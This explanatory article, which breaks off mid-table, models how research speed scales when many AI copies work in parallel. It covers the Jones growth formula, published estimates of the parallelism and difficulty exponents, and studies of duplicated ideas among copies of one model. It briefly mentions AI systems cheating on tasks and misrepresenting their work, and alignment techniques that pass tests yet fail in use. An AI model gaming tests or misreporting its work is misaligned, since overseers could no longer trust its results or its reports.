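# How much research speed is lost when many AI copies work in parallel on AI safety and on AI capabilities

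## Research teams of AI copies and the formula for research output

AI researchers mostly work at a computer, where they read papers, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Once an AI model can do this work, a laboratory can run many copies of it at the same time. The copies may share the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), and a new copy doesn't need to be hired or spend years in education. A company with a few thousand human researchers could have the equivalent of several million. How much faster would its research go? And would research that makes AI systems safer speed up as much as research that makes them more powerful?

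Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can then run a great many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. It treated such a run as one researcher's working day, which gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

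Both figures assume that a model as good as an expert will cost about as much to run as present models do, but it may cost far more. Forethought points out that if a copy needs thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand people.

AI research and development is already partly automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is still well below the share of code, and completing a project takes more than writing its code. AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work,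 and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Copies cannot yet do everything that human researchers now do, but Chan and colleagues think such full automation could come within a few years.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Better training algorithms are a typical result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. One part of it, alignment research, tries to make them pursue what their developers intend. One alignment problem is how a human or AI supervisor can train a model more capable than the supervisor. Safety and capabilities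 research sometimes overlap. For example, alignment researchers did much of the early work on training language models from human ratings of their answers, and Forethought counts that technique among the biggest advances in the models' usefulness.

### Why research differs from production

A computer chip manufacturer can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers as the first. It does not need a second chip design, because both factories can use the same one. The economist Charles Jones, in *Growth and Ideas* (2004), calls this property of ideas nonrivalry, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not leave less of it for others.

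Nonrivalry helps people who use ideas, but it makes it harder to produce ideas faster by adding researchers. If a laboratory hires a second team that does exactly what the first one does, it gets a second copy of the same design, which adds almost nothing. So a laboratory isn't guaranteed any gain from duplicating its team, even though a manufacturer can double its chip output by duplicating its production. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that extra AI researchers speed up progress only to the extent that someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results.

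### The formula

Economists describe the output of research with a formula that goes back to a growth model of the 1990s. Earlier models had made the growth rate of knowledge proportional to the number of researchers, so that a growing research workforce should have produced ever faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified version. Both Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues apply that model to AI. With a constant added to fix the units, it reads:

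dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the level that the field has reached. For capabilities research, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency: if a given performance takes half as much training computation as before, A has doubled.
- dA/dt is the rate of progress, the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are.
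- λ (lambda) is the parallelism exponent. It sets how strongly progress responds when more researchers work at once.
- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. It sets how fast further progress gets harder as the field advances.
- c is a constant. It drops out of every comparison between a larger and a smaller team.

At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Jones thought it likely that λ is below 1, because some of the added researchers will duplicate others' work. Estimates vary widely, and some are above 1. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the case of λ below 1 the "stepping on toes effect" and describe two causes. Two researchers may unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing, or two firms may knowingly race for the same patent. Racing should mostly disappear within one laboratory, since copies with the same owner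 have no patent to win from each other, but shared ownership does not by itself prevent accidental duplication. When λ is below 1, m times the researchers produce only m^λ times the progress, and this shortfall, whatever its cause, is called the parallelism penalty.

The other exponent, β, is the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, but researchers also tend to find the easy things first, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish. Dividing the formula by A shows how the balance works out for the growth rate:

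(1/A) · dA/dt = c · E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, a field that took one year to double A will take about two years to double it again.

Each field has its own pair of exponents, λ_C and β_C for capabilities research and λ_S and β_S for safety research. The safety pair is harder to define because A would have to stand for something like how well developers can make a system behave as they intend, and there is no agreed unit for that.

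### The returns ratio

Much of the writing on automated AI research concerns the returns ratio r = λ/β, which matters because of a feedback loop. Suppose that copies do all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and progress means reducing the compute needed to run the model. Doubling A then doubles the number of copies, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the last formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1.

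Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

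r can mislead about the effect of parallel work because it combines the two exponents. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has r = 2, and so does a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. But when the number of researchers jumps a thousandfold, the first field speeds up 1,000 times and the second about 32 times. r is also harder to apply to safety research, because a better alignment technique does not by itself let the same chips run more copies. The number of copies working on safety depends instead on progress in capabilities and on how the laboratory divides its chips between safety and capabilities.

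### What a thousand times as many researchers would bring

The table works out the formula for a laboratory that multiplies its researchers by 1,000 and changes nothing else.

| λ | Rate of progress, compared with before | Time for what used to take a year | Increase in researchers needed for 1,000 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | about 12 days | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | about 2 days | 10,000 times |
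| 1 | 1,000 times | about 9 hours | 1,000 times |

β does not appear, because the larger team covers the same ground as the smaller one would have, with the same difficulties along the way, and only covers it sooner. It matters once the team goes further than that.

Even in the top row, where the penalty wastes about 97% of the added labour, the field moves 32 times as fast as before. The exponent most affects the comparison between fields. If one field had λ = 0.75 and the other λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in both workforces would give the second a speed multiple less than a fifth of the first's. The gap widens with scale. The multiples are 5.6 and 3.2 for a tenfold increase, and about 32,000 and 1,000 for a millionfold increase.

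These results come from a model. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested formulas like the one it uses against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below what millions of automated researchers might produce.

### More copies or faster copies

A laboratory can also speed up research by making each copy think and work faster. This is serial speed, and the penalty does not touch it. Take a team of any size and let every member work twice as fast. The team goes through the same attempts, makes the same duplicate discoveries and sends the same messages, all in half the time, so the rate of progress doubles. Doubling the number of copies multiplies the rate by only 2^λ, which is 1.41 at λ = 0.5 and 1.68 at λ = 0.75. For N copies, each working at s times the original speed, the formula becomes:

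dA/dt = c · s · N^λ · A^(1−β)

The difference between running more copies and running them faster is large when the numbers are large. At λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in copies gives 32 times the progress. A hundredfold increase in copies that each work ten times as fast gives 100 times the progress from the same amount of thinking. Papers that combine everything into a single E for "effective labour" lose this distinction. In its count of many millions of copies, Forethought explicitly assumes that efficiency gains go into running more copies rather than running each one faster.

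The doubling holds only if everything the researchers wait for speeds up as well. Large training runs can take three months or more, and a copy that thinks ten times as fast will wait just as long for the result.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes an extreme position in favour of faster thinking over more copies. It argues that copies can share routine engineering, such as tuning settings or optimising code, but that new architectures and theoretical insights come one after another, so adding copies does not speed them up. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still produce a year's worth of such insights in a few days. In the formula, λ would be close to zero for the most original part of research. The argument rests on a theoretical model and is probably too strong as stated. Jones quotes William Petty, who observed in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely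 to be found among four million people than among four hundred. Many minds searching at once can raise the odds of an insight in the same way. However, Petty's argument requires the minds to differ, and copies of one model may differ very little.

### Three sources of loss

The exponent λ combines three problems into one number. The first is duplication, where copies pursue the same idea or reach the same result and only one of them adds anything. The second is coordination overhead, the effort copies spend dividing the work, communicating, checking each other and merging their results. The third is that some steps need the result of an earlier step, and until it arrives additional copies can only wait or do something less useful.

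The formula is least accurate for research steps that must be done in order. It uses a power of the number of researchers, which keeps rising as researchers are added, but adding copies does not shorten a chain of such steps. Partly for this reason, Trammell argues that the tools available at any moment limit how much research effort a laboratory can use.

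## Estimates of how much extra researchers add

Measuring λ directly would require staffing the same field, from the same starting point, first with a hundred researchers and then with a thousand, and comparing how long each team took to reach the same result. Nobody can do that with a whole field of human research, so economists work from records of how many researchers a field had over the years and how fast it advanced. Those records contain less information about λ than their length suggests. Most of the values in forecasts of AI progress are therefore assumptions, and the few statistical estimates range from about 0.4 to well above 1.

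### The record of human research

A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) statistically pooled earlier studies of how strongly research output responds to research inputs. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for making such estimates, the meta-analysis found fairly strong diminishing returns. That puts λ clearly below 1.

Part of the shortfall may come from poor data, though. Studies measure research input in full-time researchers, dollars or patents, and each measure can be inaccurate. If a change in the law led companies to file twice as many patents for the same research, a study that uses patents as its input would record a doubling of effort with no extra progress, and its estimate of λ would be too low.

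*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is the most influential study of the difficulty of research. For the US economy as a whole, it measures progress by total factor productivity, the output that the country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It measures research effort by the number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, a stand-in for a typical researcher's wage. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15% a year.

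Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 rather than estimating it from these figures. With that assumption, they found a β of about 3.1, which makes the returns ratio r about 0.32. Their evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not show how large the parallelism penalty is. They had to assume a value because of a problem that also affects almost every other estimate.

### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

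In the formula, a field's growth rate is c · E^λ / A^β. If a field grows steadily, that expression stays constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. E^λ grows λ times as fast as E does, and A^β grows β times as fast as A does. Writing g_E for the growth rate of research labour and g_A for the growth rate of the field's level, this means:

λ · g_E = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

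Historical data give g_A and g_E, which determine the ratio of the two exponents but not the value of either one. For the US economy, the ratio is 1.41 / 5.15, or about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues calculated slightly differently.

At the rates above, the number of American researchers doubles about every 14 years, and productivity rises by about 21% in that time.

- With λ = 1 and β = 3.65, twice as many researchers double the growth rate, and the greater difficulty of the problems that remain after a 21% advance halves it again.
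- With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.83, twice as many researchers raise the growth rate by only 41%, but the same 21% advance also makes the remaining problems harder by only 41%.

In both cases productivity keeps growing at 1.41% a year, and r is 0.27. Even with perfect records, no one could tell the economy with no penalty and problems that get harder quickly from the one with a large penalty and problems that get harder slowly. Yet a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up the first about 32 times as much as the second.

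Fluctuations in growth could in principle make it possible to estimate the two exponents separately, but those in the US data are too small. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974, and that 67 years of data therefore give about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

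They fitted both exponents anyway, using a version of the formula that allows for random fluctuations, and estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Two standard errors on either side give a range from below zero to almost 3, so by the usual statistical standard the data do not rule out that the number of researchers made no difference to productivity. When they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that additional researchers slow progress. With those six runs left out, the estimate of r is fairly precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

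### A chess program with better data

The two exponents are easier to estimate separately when research effort rises and falls without matching changes in the field's level. Erdil and colleagues found such a case in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Developers propose changes to its code, and a public platform tests each one. The platform's records give the number of tests completed each day, and the ratings of successive versions show how much less computing time each needs to play equally well. These data provided 255 observations of the program's efficiency over about a decade.

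The fit gave λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β = 0.48 (standard error 0.07). If the number of tests had no effect on progress, a link this strong would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time. At λ = 0.39, a thousandfold increase in testing would make progress about 15 times as fast.

This is the most informative estimate of λ for software, but its input is the number of tests, not the number of people. It shows how progress responds when a project tries out more changes at once, which resembles only part of what copies would do, because they would also have to decide what to try. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas explain some of the progress that the estimate attributes to the tests. Erdil and colleagues could not find data to correct for this, and they note that it could make the estimate too high or too low.

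Stockfish also shows that the simple ratio of growth rates can be far off when growth isn't steady. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, while the full fit gives 0.83.

### Where a value of 1.40 comes from

For most kinds of software, researchers have only one data point, an average rate of progress over several years. For these, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior, a spread of values considered plausible beforehand, and narrows it according to how well each value fits the data. Their prior for each exponent had a median of 1, with 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7.

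Between 2012 and 2022, the computation that computer vision algorithms needed halved every nine months. Erdil and colleagues combined that figure with the number of people who published papers in the field. The median for λ rose from 1 to 1.41, and the 90% interval narrowed to 0.29 to 6.02. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the median was 1.48 and the interval 0.27 to 6.65. These intervals include nearly every proposed value, from a severe penalty to none. With so little data, the median depends heavily on the prior.

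The supplement to the article by Chan and colleagues uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each is the average of the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method with the same kind of data, so their values of λ have the same weakness.

A λ above 1 means that there is no parallelism penalty. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by about 16,000. Something like this can happen in a small team, where a newcomer with a missing skill makes everyone else more productive. It seems implausible for a laboratory that already has thousands of researchers, and the interval around the median, from about 0.3 to 6, is too wide to support it.

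The choice affects the later acceleration as well as the first jump in speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, would leave r at 1.39, so the historical growth rates would fit equally well. But the same calculation would then give about 32 months, because the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio.

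### Values that forecasters assume

Forecasters who model a penalty for parallel work have mostly used judgement to choose an exponent below 1 for research labour. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from partly to fully automating human work and beyond, uses 0.7. In that model, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as making the existing ones 1.6 times as fast.

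In the AI Futures Model, a forecast from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, coding speed grows with the square root of the number of software engineers (λ = 0.5). AI tools worth as much as having 1.8 times as many engineers would therefore make the existing engineers about 1.34 times as fast.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a λ of 0.4 with a returns ratio of 1.25 to get a β of 0.32 for software. But it uses a λ of 0.14 to calculate its next parameter, the constant that sets the overall speed of software progress. A thousandfold increase in research input gives 16 times the progress at a λ of 0.4, but only 2.6 times at 0.14. Research input in this model is annual spending in dollars, so its λ would include any rise in the price of research.

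The lowest exponents appear in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa models research output as proportional to L^α · C^ζ, where L is research labour and C is computing power. The two exponents add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that total is between 0.12 and 0.35, so α is between 0.10 and 0.35.

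α looks like a very severe parallelism penalty, but most of it is something else. If a laboratory multiplied both its researchers and its computing power by 1,000, this model would give 250 to 1,000 times the output, which is a mild penalty or none. Output responds weakly to researchers alone because Kwa assumes that they need computing power to make use of their time. Anyone who takes α as a value for λ and then subtracts a further amount for scarce compute counts the same limit twice. Kwa describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around.

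The table compares these values. The last column shows the result of applying the central value to a thousandfold increase in research input, with everything else unchanged.

| Source | λ | Kind of value | Rate of progress with 1,000 times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | 1.33 (standard error 0.82) | Estimate | 9,800 times |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess program | 0.39 (standard error 0.08) | Estimate, for tests | 15 times |
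| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | Estimate from one data point | 17,000 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | Average of three such estimates | 16,000 times |
| Davidson | 0.7 | Assumption | 126 times |
| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | Assumption, for coding | 32 times |
| *GATE* | 0.4, elsewhere 0.14 | Assumption, for spending | 16 or 2.6 times |
| METR | 0.10 to 0.35 | Assumption, with compute held fixed | 2 to 11 times |

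For capabilities research, a λ_C between 0.4 and 0.7 is a reasonable working assumption. It agrees with the direction of the meta-analysis, and its lower end agrees with the chess estimate. The range is still wide: with a thousand times as many researchers, the speedup at the top is eight times the speedup at the bottom. The data do not rule out values outside this range, and Trammell objects that λ is not a constant.

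### Estimates of the returns ratio

There are more estimates of r, because calculating one takes only two growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates for software and adds a new one. The main estimates follow, with the replication for the US economy for comparison.

| Field | r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
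| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |
| US economy | 0.25 | about 0.14 to 0.36 (95%) | Erdil and colleagues |

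Most of the software estimates are above 1, the value at which fully automated research would begin to accelerate itself, but only the language model estimate has an interval entirely above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, gives the most weight to the chess estimate, which is slightly below 1, because the chess data are the best.

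Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, shows how these numbers are calculated. The computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the staff of leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives r, without needing a value for λ. The staff figure is fairly reliable, but sources for the computation figure differ by as much as a factor of ten. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and r was above 1 in 56% of them.

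Estimates of r can shift a great deal depending on who is counted as a researcher. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in each subfield, but language models have also benefited from work in neighbouring subfields. In a young field, a narrow count starts from a low base and usually grows faster than a broad one, which makes the estimate of r smaller.

The other choice is the scale on which to measure progress. If every doubling of efficiency on one scale counts as two doublings on another, progress on the second scale is twice as fast for the same growth in researchers, so r is twice as large even though the research is the same. This matters because most estimates for AI measure progress by how much computation or data it takes to train a model, whereas the threshold of 1 applies to the number of copies that a laboratory's chips can run. Epoch AI cautions that the threshold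 has no exact meaning for the other measures.

λ does not have this problem. A change of scale alters β, but a team that reaches a given result in half the time does so on any scale. If researchers could measure λ, they could compare it between fields much more safely than they can compare r.

### From human researchers to copies

All of these estimates come from research and software projects that humans carried out. Some causes of diminishing returns will disappear when the researchers are AI copies, and others may get worse.

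The clearest difference is in the ability of the people added. A field that grows quickly may have to hire less able people, which Erdil and colleagues mention as a reason why headcounts can overstate research input. Suppose a field triples its staff, but the newcomers are so much weaker that its effective labour only doubles. If there is no duplication or other loss, progress will also double. An estimate of λ based on headcount would then be 0.63, because three times as many researchers made twice the progress. That apparent penalty comes entirely from hiring, so it would not apply to AI copies, which are all equally able.

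Spending data have a similar flaw. When a country doubles its research budget, some of the money goes into higher wages for the same scientists. Bloom and colleagues corrected for this by dividing spending by wages, but estimates of λ based on uncorrected dollars will be too low. A laboratory that runs more copies on chips it already owns does not bid up wages. Both effects suggest that copies should do better than the human estimates imply.

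On the other hand, human researchers have studied under different people, read different papers and formed different hunches, so they spread out over a field's problems without anyone telling them to. Copies with the same weights lack most of this variety and may duplicate each other's work more often. This lowers λ for copies, but nobody knows whether it outweighs the gain from equal ability.

Human research also grew slowly enough for its institutions to adapt. American research effort grew 5.15% a year, or about thirtyfold in the 66 years to 2014. In that time universities could found new departments and scientists could open up new specialities, which gave the additional researchers different problems to work on. A laboratory that automates its research could see a much larger increase in labour within months. A λ that describes decades of gradual growth may be too high for a sudden jump,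 which would come before anyone has prepared enough separate tasks.

Finally, λ describes the effect of adding researchers, which cannot make up for a lack of ability. The formula, however, combines all researchers into one quantity of effective labour, so it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to many copies of a mediocre model. An estimate of λ is useful for copies only once each of them can do the work.

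### Safety research

None of these works estimates λ for safety research. The Bayesian estimates for AI subfields needed a count of authors and a rate of progress. Someone could count the people who write alignment papers in the same way, but safety progress has no agreed unit, so the usual method cannot estimate even r_S, the returns ratio for safety research.

λ_S is less out of reach, because it does not depend on the scale of progress. Two teams of copies, one ten times the size of the other, could start from the same point and work on the same alignment problem. If the larger team reached an agreed result in a fifth of the time, λ_S for that problem would be about 0.70, since 10^0.70 is 5. The same test on a capabilities problem would give a λ_C to compare it with. What the test does require is a reliable way to tell that both teams have reached the same result. For many capabilities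 problems a benchmark score will do. For an alignment problem, a technique can look successful in every available test and still fail in use, so the larger team might finish sooner only because it found a way to pass the tests.

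## Duplicated effort among copies of the same model

Copies of one model often repeat each other's work when nothing coordinates them. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had six agents try to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could write code, run experiments and act on the results, but could not see what the others were doing. Within their first two experiments, five of the six found the same improvement, which was to halve the amount of text the program processes at each step. About a third of the team's 50 experiments were duplicates.

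In a comparison run, a single agent that also had 50 experiments produced a better program than the best of the six. The single agent had to run its experiments one after another, but each could build on everything it had already learned. Each setup was run only once, though the gap was about six times the usual variation between runs.

### Why copies have the same ideas

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token at random, with probabilities set by its weights and its context, meaning everything in front of it in the current session. If two copies have the same weights and the same instructions, an idea that has a 50% chance of coming first in one copy also has a 50% chance in the other. The random draws change the wording and sometimes the idea, but the most likely ideas are the same for both copies. Trammell counts this sameness as an advantage for getting new copies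 started, but it also means that they tend to start with the same ideas.

Copies that work separately also don't know what the others have tried. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4o were much less varied when each came from a separate session. In a single session, a model can see its earlier ideas and suggest something different.

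### How many directions the copies cover

Suppose a field has K equally promising directions, and each of N copies picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. One copy misses a particular direction with probability 1 − 1/K, and all N copies miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. The expected number of distinct directions is therefore:

K · (1 − (1 − 1/K)^N)

If 1,000 copies each choose one of 1,000 directions independently and at random, they cover about 632 directions on average. The other 368 copies repeat a direction another copy has taken. This loss is fairly mild. If progress is proportional to the number of directions covered, 1,000 copies make 632 times the progress of one copy, so λ, the exponent relating progress to the number of copies, is 0.93.

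Copies that favour the same directions cover fewer distinct ones. If a share p_i of all choices falls on direction i, the expected number of distinct directions chosen is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over all directions. The table compares choices spread evenly over all 1,000 directions with two cases in which ten favourites get 50% or 90% of the choices and the other 990 share the rest equally.

| Copies | Even choice | Half the choices on ten favourites | 90% of the choices on ten favourites |
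|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 59 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 403 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 994 | 639 |

If 90% of choices fall on ten favourite directions, 1,000 copies cover only 105 directions, which corresponds to a λ of 0.67. Strong shared preferences could therefore produce a penalty about as large as the one in Davidson's model, even without counting losses from coordination or waiting.

The model also shows why λ may not be constant. If each copy is equally likely to choose any direction, going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies raises the number of directions being pursued only from 632 to 1,000, so λ is 0.2 over that range. In a real field, results open up new directions, but only as fast as the results arrive.

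Some of this concentration may be sensible, since the directions the copies favour may also be the best ones. But a hundredth copy running the same experiment adds little, even when the direction is excellent.

### How good the best attempt is

A laboratory may instead put all its copies on one problem and keep the best attempt. If the attempts are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Even with full independence, going from 10 attempts to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. Extra attempts help more if a few are worth far more than a normal distribution would predict, which may be true of some discoveries.

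Copies of one model are not independent. The quality of each attempt has a part that all the copies share, such as a common misunderstanding of the problem, and a part of its own. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and picking the best attempt exploits only the rest. Writing M_N for the gain from N independent attempts:

gain = √(1 − ρ) · M_N

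At ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is √0.1, or about 0.32, so the gains from 10, 100 and 1,000 copies shrink to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations. A thousand copies then do about as well as four independent researchers, and a million about as well as ten.

The value of 0.9 is an illustration, and it may be too high for long projects. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent, from the same starting point, often levelled off at very different scores. Each run tended to stay close to one approach and refine it. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the agents that got further after the shared first improvement also followed separate paths. Both results suggest that duplication is worst at the beginning, when every copy has the same context, as happens when a laboratory launches a large new batch of copies.

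The benefit of several attempts also depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents reached a best score 21% higher than a single agent's on an optimisation problem from a programming contest, but did no better than one agent at training a small language model.

### Measurements of similar ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si et al., 2024) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. Ideas counted as duplicates if their text was very similar to that of an earlier idea. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were distinct, and each new batch contained fewer new ideas than the last. The model repeated itself even though its prompt listed the titles of all the earlier ideas and asked for something different.

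In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) later looked for the same pattern in more general writing. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request. They then scored the similarity of each pair of answers with a program that compares meanings, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request were only a little more varied, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

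These scores make the answers seem more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. Neither study measured how similar human answers would be.

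Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest were spread thinly over dozens of alternatives. Uneven preferences like this reduce coverage in the model above, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

The most relevant tests use research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models access to papers published up to 2025 in four areas of computer science and collected more than 90,000 proposals. Its diversity score measures how much of a proposal, from the problem to the research plan, matches no similar proposal in the same group. Human papers from 2026 scored 84% to 88%. When the prompt named only the area, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Scout scored 35% to 43%.

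Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a smaller gap in a much larger collection of ideas. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, and these were only 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas. The gap is probably smaller partly because they started their agents from many different sets of five papers, which already made the ideas more varied, whereas the low scores from Zhong and colleagues come from copies that all had the same starting instructions.

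Reviewers who judge ideas one at a time can't detect this duplication. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow a few templates.

More varied ideas seem to go with better research. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. *FML-bench* (2025), another benchmark of research agents, found that agents built on the same model tended to do better when they explored more widely. Both findings are correlations, and unusual ideas are often worse. Zhong and colleagues report that expert reviewers, who did not know where proposals came from, gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

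### Measurements of shared errors

Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more answer options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

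More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in a separate comparison of 130 models. If the trend continues, a laboratory will get less variety from using several companies' models as the models improve. However, the models were answering exam questions, and their errors in open-ended research may be less alike.

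### Ways to make copies differ

Trammell argues that high ability does not make up for copies being alike. A hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the hundred would share the same biases. But Trammell expects the problem to shrink, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. Further training could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size. The available measurements mostly concern simpler remedies than such training.

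One remedy is to assign each copy a different direction. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of using 200 trials to improve a language model's training program. In some teams, each agent had its own role, such as working on the model's architecture or its optimisation method. Some teams had a shared log of every earlier trial and its result. The table gives the effective number of ideas, which would equal the actual number if every idea were equally common. The score started at 1.0810, and lower is better.

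| Arrangement | Effective number of ideas | Improvements found | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with roles and a shared log | 134.8 | 16 | 1.0731 |
| Ten agents with roles but no log | 121.7 | 3 | 1.0774 |
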